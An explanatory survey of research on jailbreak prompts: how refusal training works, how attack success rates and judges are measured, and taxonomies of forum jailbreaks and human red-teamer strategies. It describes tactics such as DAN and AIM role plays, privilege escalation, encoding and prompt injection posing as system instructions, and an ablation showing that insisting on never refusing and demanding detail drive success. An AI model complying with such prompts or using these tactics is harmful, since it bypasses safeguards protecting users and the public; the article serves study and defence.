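# Writing jailbreak prompts with AI assistants, and what studies of human jailbreakers show about their tactics

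## What a jailbreak prompt is and how success is counted

A jailbreak prompt is text that gets a large language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Developers train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests for things like malware or help with violence. The term comes from software security, where jailbreaking means getting around a manufacturer's restrictions on its software. People write jailbreak prompts in ordinary language, without programming, and trade them on internet forums. Researchers have since used language models to do part of the writing.

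In *Don't Listen To Me*, a study in which 92 people tried to write jailbreak prompts, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) divide the attacker's message into two parts. The malicious query *q* is the forbidden request, and the jailbreak prompt *p* is the text the attacker adds to it. The model usually refuses *q* alone but answers *p* + *q* if the jailbreak works. The division is useful because some prompts work with many different queries. Yu and colleagues also assume black-box access, which means that the attacker, like anyone with an account, can type into the public interface and read the replies but cannot see the model's parameters or training data.

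### How models learn to refuse

A model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, and is then trained to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 to refuse. The developers gave a model sensitive requests along with the written policy that covered each one, recorded its reasoning and answers, and discarded the answers that a second model found unsafe. They then trained on the requests and recorded answers without the policy text, so that the model learned to apply the rules from memory. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's better answers. Here the reward depended on whether the model had refused when it should.

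This kind of training teaches a model to answer some prompts and refuse others, and rewording a prompt can change the outcome. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the same technical information about pyrotechnics in two wordings. It answered the neutral version completely and refused the slightly more suspicious one in a single line.

This brittleness comes from a conflict between two aims. Developers build these models to satisfy the user and also to withhold what policy forbids. Yu and colleagues describe a jailbreak prompt as pushing the model to put the first aim above the second. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this failure "competing objectives" and names a second, "mismatched generalization". General training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it was never taught to refuse. *Building Safe GenAI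 Applications*, an overview by Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), mentions that GPT-4 was initially vulnerable to requests in languages that have little written material online and that its safety training had not covered.

In 2023, attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts that Wei and colleagues tried against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They argued that making models larger would not solve the problem, because the conflict lies in the training objective. This explanation is plausible and widely repeated, but it is a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) presents it as a prominent hypothesis and says that the specific reasons safeguards fail remain poorly understood.

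OpenAI responded by rewarding models for the content of their answers instead of for refusing. For GPT-5, the reward was *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* measures helpfulness and *s* measures compliance with the safety policy, each from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that seriously breaks the policy has *s* = 0, so its reward is 0 however useful it is. A refusal that gives its reasons and offers a safe alternative can still get a fairly high reward. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The new scheme made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety on openly malicious ones about the same. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later method, also aims for explanations and constructive alternatives but keeps the refusal. Attackers should gain less from disguising their intent when the score depends on what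 the answer contains, although helpfulness and safety can still conflict.

Training is also no longer the only barrier. Anthropic protects Claude Fable 5 with classifiers (separate models that screen for harmful exchanges), access controls and monitoring. It set the classifiers to block a wider margin of borderline requests than before, which leads to over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. Developers have not found a setting that eliminates both over-refusal and undesirable responses to harmful requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models.

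### Readable prompts, meaningless strings and prompt injection

Yu and colleagues study only readable prompts, with fluent wording and a clear meaning. Other attacks use a model's parameters to compute which characters, added to a query, most raise the probability of a compliant answer. This search tends to produce meaningless strings, some of which also work on closed models. But Purpura and colleagues note that perplexity filters, which measure how improbable a text is as language, commonly stop such strings. A readable prompt is unlikely to trigger such a filter and can be written without access to the model's internals.

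Jailbreaking also differs from prompt injection, although writers often blur the two. In a jailbreak, the user writes the attack to get past limits that the developer set. In a prompt injection, material that the model reads, such as a web page or a document in a database, contains instructions meant to override what the user or developer asked, and the user may well be the victim. Purpura and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection and use "prompt injection" more broadly, for any malicious instruction disguised as benign.

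### Attacker, target and judge

In a jailbreak experiment, an attacker writes a prompt, a target model answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a success. The attacker and the judge can each be a person or a language model. In most automated systems, the judge's verdict goes back to an attacker model, which revises the prompt and tries again.

This work started with two projects in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used one language model to write test cases for another. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. The attacker model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. When the researchers trained the attacker with reinforcement learning to provoke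 offensive replies, the rate passed 40%. By then the attacker had converged on a single pattern that worked, and its questions had lost most of their variety. The same word appeared in 78% of them.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk chat assistants into bad behaviour. They collected 38,961 attacks and asked the workers to rate their own success from 0 to 4. Models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types of model showed no such trend. Neither project dealt with jailbreak prompts in the strict sense, since much of what they looked for was offensive talk rather than answers to forbidden requests. But together they set up the comparison between attacks written by people and attacks written by machines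 that later work has pursued.

### The attack success rate

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of malicious queries, that the judge counts as successful. Most published rates count queries rather than attempts, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A query often counts as a success if any one of several attempts on it succeeds, so more attempts raise the rate even when no single attempt is more likely to succeed.

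The arithmetic is simple. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, then all *K* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If *p* = 0.1 and *K* = 20, all twenty tries fail with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12. An attack that succeeds on 10% of single tries therefore succeeds at least once on about 88% of queries.

The formula assumes that every query is equally hard. If one query in ten always succeeds and the other nine always fail, the success rate is 10% after one try and still 10% after twenty. Real collections of queries fall between these two cases, so converting a success rate at one number of tries into a rate at another requires the results for each query.

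Published comparisons have not accounted for the number of tries each method gets. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, based on the best of 392 responses per query, and 31% for a rival, based on a single response. Over 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues then took 160 queries from a benchmark by Chu and colleagues and sent each one to the model Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times, with no jailbreak prompt and at a setting that makes replies vary widely. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the queries. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original benchmark had reached 88%, but the comparison is rough because a different judge was used. Some of the queries were also hardly forbidden. Of ten about political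 activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

The number of tries allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attacks on the open model Vicuna, one that repeatedly rewrites the query and one that wraps it in layers of fiction. When rewriting had up to 25 tries and the fiction attack had one, their success rates were 64% and 32%. With at most five tries each, the rates were 16% for rewriting and 66% for the fiction attack. The five-try limit also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

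The threshold for success can change the reported rate even more. The loosest rule in common use counts any reply without certain stock refusal phrases as a success. By that rule, translating queries into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. When a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were, the rate fell to 2.7%. Of the 50 Vicuna replies the researchers reviewed, 31 had only translated the request back into English. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict threshold, counting a jailbreak as successful only if the answer is relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use.

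Developers choose their own points on this scale. In its safety tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI checks whether the model produced anything its policy disallows. It selected difficult conversations for these tests, so the error rates do not describe ordinary use. SecurityWeek, a computer security news site, reported a dispute over what counts as a jailbreak. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of what the hacker called useful information on sensitive topics from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and deliver meaningful help. Screenshots cannot settle the dispute without an agreed threshold for success.

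Researchers who study human attackers must also decide whether to pool results across people. If one person makes 90 attempts and succeeds in 45, while ten others make one attempt each and fail, the pooled success rate is 45% even though only one of the eleven people succeeded. About 80% of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected came from about 15% of the workers, and some workers were much more successful than others. Ganguli and colleagues reran their analysis accounting for prolific and unusually skilled workers, and their main results held. Pooling can also raise the success rate in the same way as extra tries. If a query counts as broken once anybody breaks it, twenty people with a 10% chance each will break it about 88% of the time.

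### When the judge is wrong

Even with an agreed threshold, a judge makes mistakes, and the mistakes do not cancel out. Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The reported rate will then be, on average,

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that an attack breaks half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge correctly labels 90% of successes on the first system but also counts 30% of failures as successes, the measured success rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the second system, the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge's error rates differ between the two.

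*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four established judge models with annotators, who labelled 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced selection of these replies, the judges did little better than chance. One was right only 45% of the time about Llama-3.1-8B's replies to undisguised requests. The title overstates how unreliable judges are, because the annotators saw only replies that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals.

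Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reports more favorable results. On 400 replies that included refusals, six common judges reached F1 scores between 81.2% and 92.5% against human labels. (F1 combines precision, the share of claimed successes that are real, with recall, the share of real successes that the judge finds.) The two most accurate, JADES and StrongREJECT, break the verdict into parts instead of asking for a single overall impression. On a second set, taken from *JailMeter* (2026) and containing no refusals, the weakest judge had a precision of 64.7%, so more than a third of the successes it claimed were false. *JailMeter* itself shows a similar spread among eight methods, and the judge from one attack paper had a precision of only 53%. Judges are therefore much less reliable on doubtful replies than on the ordinary mix.

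Doubtful replies matter most when an attack makes many tries, because false positives accumulate across tries just as real successes do. The lowest false positive rate on Mu's first set was 5.8%. If errors at that rate were independent, twenty failed tries would produce at least one false success about 70% of the time. Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but more tries would still produce more false successes. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered tries had the highest raw success rate, but the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision. The paper recommends this correction and collecting several flagged replies for each query before counting the query as broken.

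A judge may also pass an answer that is cooperative and detailed but wrong. Wu and colleagues assembled 154 replies in which models had given a deliberately false answer instead of refusing. Five existing judging methods counted between 57% and 96% of them as successful jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues' own method splits an answer into steps, checks each step by web search, checks that the order would work, and then scores the whole answer. On three of four public benchmarks, it reclassified between 22.1% and 51.0% of sampled earlier "successes" as invalid. The method needs more work, since it still passed 42% of the deliberately false answers, and nobody had separately confirmed that each of those answers was false. It also doesn't replace other measures, because a model that tries to help with a crime but gets the details wrong has still broken its policy. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for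 Safety* would have marked such an answer as harmful.

### Coding and agreement

All of these checks treat human labels as the truth, so their reliability depends on how people produce those labels. Qualitative researchers call the labeling process coding. In inductive coding, they read the material without fixed categories, give each recurring feature a short label (a code), group related codes into broader themes, and debate the definitions until they can record them in a codebook. Two coders then apply the codebook separately. The percentage of items on which they agree overstates their consistency, because some matches happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two coders agree on 90% of items and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.8. Perfect agreement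 gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Yu and colleagues sorted jailbreak prompts from online forums using a codebook built by three researchers. The two coders who applied it agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.873. Agreement on whether an attack has succeeded is harder to reach. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate a sample of 1,000 attacks and compared their ratings with the attackers' own. Fleiss's kappa, a related measure for more than two raters, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to yes or no. The yes-or-no figure rose to 0.55 without the attackers' ratings.

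## 448 jailbreak prompts collected from online forums

Yu and colleagues coded 448 jailbreak prompts from FlowGPT and Jailbreak Chat, two websites for sharing prompts, and from GitHub pages, three Reddit forums and two Discord channels. They collected some with a program that skipped prompts forum users had voted down, and copied others by hand, sometimes from screenshots. They removed duplicates but kept every variant of well-known prompts such as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), in which the user tells ChatGPT to play an AI without rules.

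These choices affect every average that follows, because the collection over-represents prompts that forum users thought effective, and a popular prompt with ten variants is counted ten times.

### Five categories and ten patterns

The codebook has five categories. Four of them divide into ten patterns, and the fifth holds prompts that combine several approaches.

The largest category, with 218 prompts, is virtual AI simulation. The user asks the model to imitate a version of itself with special privileges (superior mode), a version of itself with its behaviour reversed (opposite mode) or an invented model with whatever abilities the user describes (alternate model). Another 141 prompts use role play, in which the user gives the model a character, often a rude or immoral one (defined persona), or sets a fictional scene, such as a world without laws (imagined scenario).

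In the 42 structured response prompts, the attacker dictates the form of the answer. The model might have to reply in an uncommon language or in Pig Latin (language translation), continue an opening the attacker wrote (text continuation) or treat the malicious query as part of a program to run (program execution). Only 10 prompts use disguised intent, where the user claims to be testing the model (research and testing) or joking (joking pretext). The remaining 37 are hybrids. One describes an imaginary world without legal restrictions and has the model simulate an AI that lives there and talks to its creator.

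To write the malicious queries, each researcher drafted questions that OpenAI's usage policies would forbid. The group then met to discard duplicates and vote on the most relevant questions. They ended up with 161 queries: 37 asking for harmful instructions, 37 for hate speech, 26 for sensitive information, 23 for misinformation, 20 for explicit content and 18 for malware. The queries average between 7 and 16 words, depending on the category, while the jailbreak prompts average 293, so the jailbreak prompt makes up almost all of the model's input.

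### Two measures of success

Pairing every prompt with every query would have produced more than 72,000 combinations for each model. To reduce that number, Yu and colleagues sampled queries evenly across the groups. They sent each combination five times to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, because a model's replies vary from one try to the next. Two annotators labelled each reply, and a third decided when they disagreed. A refusal scored 0, a non-refusal with almost nothing useful in it scored 1, a general answer scored 2, and a detailed answer scored 3.

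Yu and colleagues calculated two figures from these scores. Expected Maximum Harmfulness (EMH) describes the worst case. For a jailbreak prompt tested on a set of queries *Q*, with *N* replies to each query,

EMH = (1 / |*Q*|) × Σ *m*(*q*),

where |*Q*| is the number of queries, *m*(*q*) is the highest score among the *N* replies to query *q*, and the sum runs over all the queries. Jailbreak Success Rate (JSR) describes the average case:

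JSR = *c* / (*N* × |*Q*|),

where *c* is the number of replies that score above a threshold *T*.

Suppose a prompt receives these invented scores on three queries:

| | Five replies | Highest score | Replies above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Query B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Query C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

EMH is (3 + 1 + 0) / 3, or about 1.33. With *T* = 0, JSR is 6 / 15, or 0.40. Because EMH uses only the highest score from each set of replies, it would tend to rise if the researchers collected more replies, whereas JSR would not.

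Yu and colleagues set *T* to zero, so any reply that isn't a refusal counts as a success. In the example, five of the six successes are the nearly empty answers to query B. If *T* were 1, only the one detailed answer would count, and JSR would drop from 0.40 to 0.07. The researchers argue that the model should have refused, and that a model that goes along with the prompt gives the attacker something to build on. Their definition is sensible for counting policy failures, but it is a poor measure of how much an attacker gains.

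*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) calls the focus on whether the model refused the most significant oversight of earlier automated evaluations. It also reports that jailbreaks that bypass safety training tend to make the model less capable, so empty or poor answers would be more common among apparent successes.

Searching replies for stock refusal phrases is an especially crude way to apply such a rule. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three experts, and the phrase search passed 64.2% of the replies the experts rejected. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by having people read the replies. They also published the annotators' labels, so anyone can recompute the results with a stricter threshold, but the replies themselves are available only on request.

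### What worked, and for which requests

The table gives the results for all three models together. The last two columns show JSR for the easiest and the hardest group of queries.

| Category | Prompts | Mean length (words) | EMH | JSR | JSR, misinformation | JSR, explicit content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid strategies | 37 | 318 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Virtual AI simulation | 218 | 359 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
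| Role play | 141 | 253 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Disguised intent | 10 | 40 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Structured response | 42 | 117 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

Most attempts failed, even under the lenient threshold. The best category of prompt succeeded 29% of the time and the worst 20%. Success depended more on what was requested than on the category of prompt. In every category, misinformation was the easiest content to obtain and explicit content the hardest. With disguised intent, for example, the success rate was 39% for misinformation and 4% for explicit content. Yu and colleagues report no success rate for the malicious queries without a jailbreak prompt, so some of the misinformation requests may not have needed one.

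JSR also varied widely within each category, with standard deviations from 0.36 to 0.42, close to the largest possible for rates with these averages. This suggests that a given prompt, paired with a given query, tended to work either nearly every time or hardly ever, so an attacker whose first try fails would do better to change the prompt than to resend it.

GPT-4 was the most resistant of the three models on both measures, and hybrid prompts worked best against it. Yu and colleagues attribute its resistance to newer reinforcement learning techniques and suggest that hybrids' complexity makes them hard to detect. Both explanations are guesses, since the developers keep the workings of these systems private.

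Longer prompts did slightly better. The correlation between a prompt's length in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) and its JSR was 0.2074, with a probability of about 0.00001 that a link this strong would arise by chance. Yu and colleagues conclude that longer and more complex prompts could help an attacker. But length accounts for only about 4% of the variance in JSR (the square of the correlation). Even that may partly reflect the kind of prompt, because hybrids and simulated AIs are the longest prompts on average and also the most successful.

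### Four prompts that worked on all three models

Four of the 448 prompts had an average JSR above 0.5 and an average EMH above 1 across all three models. One simulates an AI, one uses role play and two are hybrids. Yu and colleagues call them universal jailbreak prompts. The name is generous, because a prompt could reach an EMH of 1 without producing any useful answers, if the best reply to every query were merely a non-refusal. Still, each prompt worked on models from two companies. Yu and colleagues suggest that the companies' training data or design choices may be similar enough to leave the same gaps.

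To find out why such prompts worked, Yu and colleagues ran an ablation on the highest-scoring one, known online as AIM, altering one component at a time and measuring what changed. The prompt sets up two fictional characters, one who asks questions and one, played by the model, who answers. It describes at length the second character's lack of ethical or legal limits, emphasizes that this character never refuses, and includes an instruction to give detailed answers. The researchers made ten altered versions and tested them on requests for misinformation.

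The characters' names mattered least. Giving the answering character a plain name made almost no difference, which fits the fact that many DAN variants differ only in the AI's name and work about equally well. Renaming the questioner weakened the prompt slightly more. The questioner was originally named after Niccolò Machiavelli, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the model picked up the name's association with indifference to morality.

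Two other components were far more important. JSR fell by almost half when the researchers removed either all the emphasis on the character's immorality or all the insistence on never refusing. Replacing the repeated statements with a short one preserved much more of the effect, so most of the effect comes from the instruction itself, and repetition adds to it. Removing the demand for detail mainly lowered EMH. The model still complied about as often, but its most harmful answers became less specific.

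The ablation covers one prompt and the easiest group of queries, so it cannot show that other prompts depend on the same components. It did shape the researchers' later automated system, which makes three changes to failed prompts, two of which are insisting that the model not refuse and demanding detail.

### An earlier taxonomy of 78 prompts

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, one of the sites Yu and colleagues later used. They also found ten patterns, but grouped them into three types and let a prompt belong to more than one. A pretending prompt changes the setting of the conversation but keeps the same question. An attention-shifting prompt also changes the task, for instance from answering a question to continuing a story. In privilege escalation, the attacker tells the model outright that its restrictions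 no longer apply.

By this scheme, 97% of the prompts involve pretending, 18% privilege escalation and 6% attention shifting. The two taxonomies look different mainly because Yu and colleagues split pretending into role play and virtual AI simulation, which together make up 80% of the 448 prompts. Much of the apparent variety of forum jailbreaks comes from the coders' choice to separate fictional people from fictional AIs.

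Liu and colleagues tested the prompts on 40 questions from eight areas that OpenAI's policy prohibited, with five tries on each of two models, for a total of 31,200 queries. On GPT-4, the jailbreak prompts succeeded 74.6% of the time, against 29.0% for the questions alone. (The paper's text gives the GPT-4 figure as 87.2%, but according to its tables that is the rate for GPT-3.5.) Both GPT-4 rates are too high, because in two of the eight areas, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, the models answered every question with or without a jailbreak. Excluding those areas, the rates are 66% with a jailbreak prompt and 5% without one, which widens the gap from about 46 percentage points to 61.

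The ranking of patterns is less secure. Prompts that have the model simulate being jailbroken ranked first, at 93.5%, and those that hide the question in a program ranked last, at 69.0%, but each of these patterns is represented by only two prompts. Yu and colleagues' ranking is similar, with simulated AIs near the top and structured responses at the bottom, though the two studies' sources overlap, which makes this weaker confirmation than it looks. Liu and colleagues also noticed that the program prompts sometimes failed because ChatGPT explained what the code did and never got to the forbidden question.

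### A larger collection, and who wrote it

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They measured how many single-character edits it would take to turn each prompt into each of the others, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find 131 clusters of prompts, which they call "communities". About 91% of the clusters contain fewer than nine prompts, so there are a few large families and many small ones.

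The method groups prompts by shared wording, so two role plays that share only a tactic would fall into different clusters. Yu and colleagues' coders grouped prompts by idea instead. Still, when Shen and colleagues read the 11 largest clusters, they found familiar tactics, often several in the same cluster. One cluster combines false claims of special privileges with instructions to disregard earlier rules and to make up an answer when the model does not know one.

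Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and the most prolific refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. New prompts tended to appear on Reddit or Discord first and reach prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. One cluster that began on Discord took more than three months to reach those websites because its users asked each other to keep the prompts off public sites, where developers might notice them. Collections from public forums probably miss some of the prompts that their authors most wanted to protect.

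Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts, five from each of the 11 largest clusters, on six models with 390 questions. On GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 0.685, compared with 0.410 for the questions alone. The effect varied widely by topic. The jailbreak prompts raised the rate for fraud from 0.007 to 0.632. They lowered it for political lobbying from 0.967 to 0.896, because some of the fictional characters refused a task that the model would otherwise have done. Prompt length had a correlation of 0.156 with success, but 55 prompts are too few to distinguish that from zero.

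These rates are much higher than the 0.20 to 0.29 that Yu and colleagues measured, even though Shen and colleagues used a stricter rule that required an actual answer to the question. Two differences may explain part of the gap. Shen and colleagues took their prompts from the largest clusters, which may have spread because they worked, and many of their questions needed no jailbreak. But their prompts also succeeded 59% of the time on hate speech, a topic in both studies where GPT-3.5 usually refused the bare question. No category in Yu and colleagues' study did better than 27% across its three models. The most likely remaining reason is that the companies had changed their models between the tests.

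### Are real jailbreaks complicated?

The forum collections suggest that jailbreak prompts are elaborate. Those collected by Shen and colleagues average 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts from the same sites, and they grew longer over 2023. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, which analyzes 2.2 million logged chatbot conversations, including general use and two public hacking events at the DEF CON security conference.

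Creo and colleagues sampled about 104,000 conversations and measured the users' messages in twelve ways, including length, vocabulary variety, readability, and how much a compression program could shrink the text. They compared successful jailbreaks, failed ones and normal conversations using Cliff's delta. This is the probability that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from another, minus the probability that it scores lower. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither group tends to score higher.

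The average over all 36 comparisons was 0.016, but positive and negative values cancel in an average, so the individual results are a better guide. Only three exceeded 0.15, the researchers' limit for a negligible difference. The largest difference was in length, at 0.20, which means that a random message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time. User messages did not become more complex over time. Creo and colleagues conclude that people have reached a practical ceiling in writing jailbreaks, and that talk of an endless arms race is mistaken.

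Their definition of a jailbreak weakens that conclusion. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's were. By this rule, a crude joke that gets a crude reply is a successful jailbreak, while a polite request for malware inside a long role play may count as normal conversation. The analysis therefore shows that people who get toxic replies from chatbots mostly write ordinary messages, not that forum prompts are simple, so it conflicts with Shen and colleagues less than it first appears to.

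### Whether the prompts still work

Forum prompts quickly become less effective once developers respond. Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 0.685 on the March 2023 version, 0.671 on the June version and 0.103 on the November version. The rate for questions asked without a jailbreak prompt stayed at about 0.41, so the model had not become more cautious about the topics. It had also begun to refuse simple arithmetic questions that followed one of the old prompts. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves.

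That safeguard was easy to weaken. Paraphrasing the prompts by machine or adding typing errors raised the average success rate again, to between 27% and 39%. Three unchanged prompts from the smaller clusters succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version, which suggests that they kept working because they were less well known.

Later tests show a similar but uneven decline. In *ForgeDAN* (2025), human-written DAN prompts succeeded between 4.42% and 40.96% of the time across four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma-2-9B. Neither test covers the leading models of late 2026, on which a prompt copied unchanged from a 2023 forum will probably fail. Developers have had years to train against the public collections, a use Chao and colleagues suggest for their own archive of jailbreaks. Some developers now also screen conversations with separate classifiers. Older open models are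 more exposed because their developers cannot update the copies people have already downloaded.

The tactics have lasted better than the wording. Nguyen and colleagues also tried the 2023 layered-fiction attack, a form of imagined scenario, on the newer open model Qwen3-8B. It succeeded on half of the 50 queries according to a judge model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were, but on none according to a classifier trained on human preferences.

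## Interviews with 28 people who attack language models

Forum collections contain finished prompts but not the failed attempts behind them. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people about how and why they attack language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The study uses grounded theory, a qualitative method that builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing one chosen beforehand.

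### Recruitment and coding

The researchers first approached people who were most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They stopped at 28 because later interviews added little to their categories. The participants' jobs included professor, artist, software engineer, penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems to find their weaknesses) and inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

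The interviews took place by video call and lasted about 57 minutes each, 1,603 minutes in total. After the first one, the researchers asked participants to share their screens and attack a model live, because concrete examples made the conversation more productive.

The coders worked inductively, attaching 265 tags to more than 2,000 passages and then grouping the tags into 16 categories. Two researchers coded the first three interviews together and invited one of those interviewees to be a third coder for his knowledge of the social questions involved. The three then divided ten interviews among themselves and coded two more together, and the first author coded the remaining 13 alone.

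A single coder handled 23 of the 28 interviews, and one of the three coders had been a subject of the study. The coders aligned their coding by discussion, and Inie and colleagues give no agreement statistic comparable to the kappa that Yu and colleagues reported for forum prompts. This method is reasonable for finding the range of things people do but poor for counting how many do each, so Inie and colleagues mostly avoid counts. When they write that "many" or "several" participants mentioned something, they mean between 7 and 13.

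### Five traits of the activity

Participants had no common name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others preferred words like alchemy and spellcasting. Inie and colleagues chose "LLM red teaming" (large language model red teaming) and defined it by five traits.

People who attack language models are looking for the models' limits. One participant said that prompt engineering means getting a model to do what you want, while red teaming means getting it to do what you want but its creators don't. The participants' most common metaphor was a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to get past.

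The red teaming in these interviews is also non-malicious and manual. No participant expressed any interest in causing harm or breaking the law, and all wrote prompts by hand. Both traits partly result from the study's design. Inie and colleagues set out to study manual work, and they define red teaming as something that "ethical hackers" do in the open, which excludes criminals.

The fourth trait is that the work is collective. Participants borrowed and modified each other's prompts and were careful to give credit. One described the scene as perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter who passed ideas around like improv actors. Members of a professional red team said they had started with an academic framework, found it unsuited to systems that produce text, and gone back to building a toolkit, as Twitter users had been doing.

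The last trait, which the researchers call an "alchemist mindset", is a willingness to mix things together without knowing why they work. Most participants kept no orderly record of their prompts or the results, although many thought they should. Most of those outside professional teams spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack.

### Curiosity, fun and concern

Most participants attacked models in their own time and for their own reasons. Some were curious and spent an hour or two trying to find out what a model would do. Most found it fun, and a failed attack could be as entertaining as a successful one. Many were also worried about the technology. One participant wanted the public to see that the safeguards on OpenAI's models would fail against a clever opponent.

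The interviewees' worries often differed from those in the news. Several doubted that offensive language was the most serious problem. The harms they raised most often were misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on any system that takes instructions in ordinary language. One had explained prompt injection to someone who then used it on a website that generated illustrated children's stories, and the stories began to show decapitations.

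Participants also had outside incentives. Some worked in security or language research, one hoped someone would hire him to attack models, and many mentioned the credit they got online. One participant's post of a pop song rewritten in the style of Chaucer reached about 100,000 people.

### Twelve strategies in five groups

Inie and colleagues distinguish a strategy, which is a general approach, from a technique, which is a concrete way of carrying it out. They sorted what participants described into 12 strategies.

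| Group | Strategy | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encode | Puts the request or the answer into program code, a database query or a simple encoding |
| Language | Prompt injection | Adds text that poses as a system instruction, to override the developer's own |
| Language | Stylizing | Adjusts the tone or wording, or supplies examples of the desired output |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation | Uses moves that work on people, such as distraction, appeals to good intentions or gradually larger requests |
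| Rhetoric | Socratic questioning | Asks naive-sounding questions that allude to a social group, to bring out bias |
| Possible worlds | Emulations | Has the model imitate a computer on which anything the attacker describes exists |
| Possible worlds | World building | Describes a world or situation in which the forbidden act is acceptable |
| Fictionalizing | Switching genres | Asks for the content as a poem, a game or a forum post |
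| Fictionalizing | Re-storying | Continues an existing narrative but turns it towards a different goal |
| Fictionalizing | Roleplaying | Gives the model a character, or speaks from a position of authority |
| Stratagems | Scattershot | Regenerates the reply, starts a fresh conversation or makes the output more random |
| Stratagems | Meta-prompting | Asks the model itself for help with the attack |

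The possible-worlds strategies change the ethics or physics of the setting, whereas the fictionalizing ones use genres and characters that probably appeared in the model's training data. A researcher could put many role plays in either category. The count of 35 techniques is one too high because the taxonomy lists stop sequences (markers that make a model treat the user's input as finished) twice, under code and under prompt injection.

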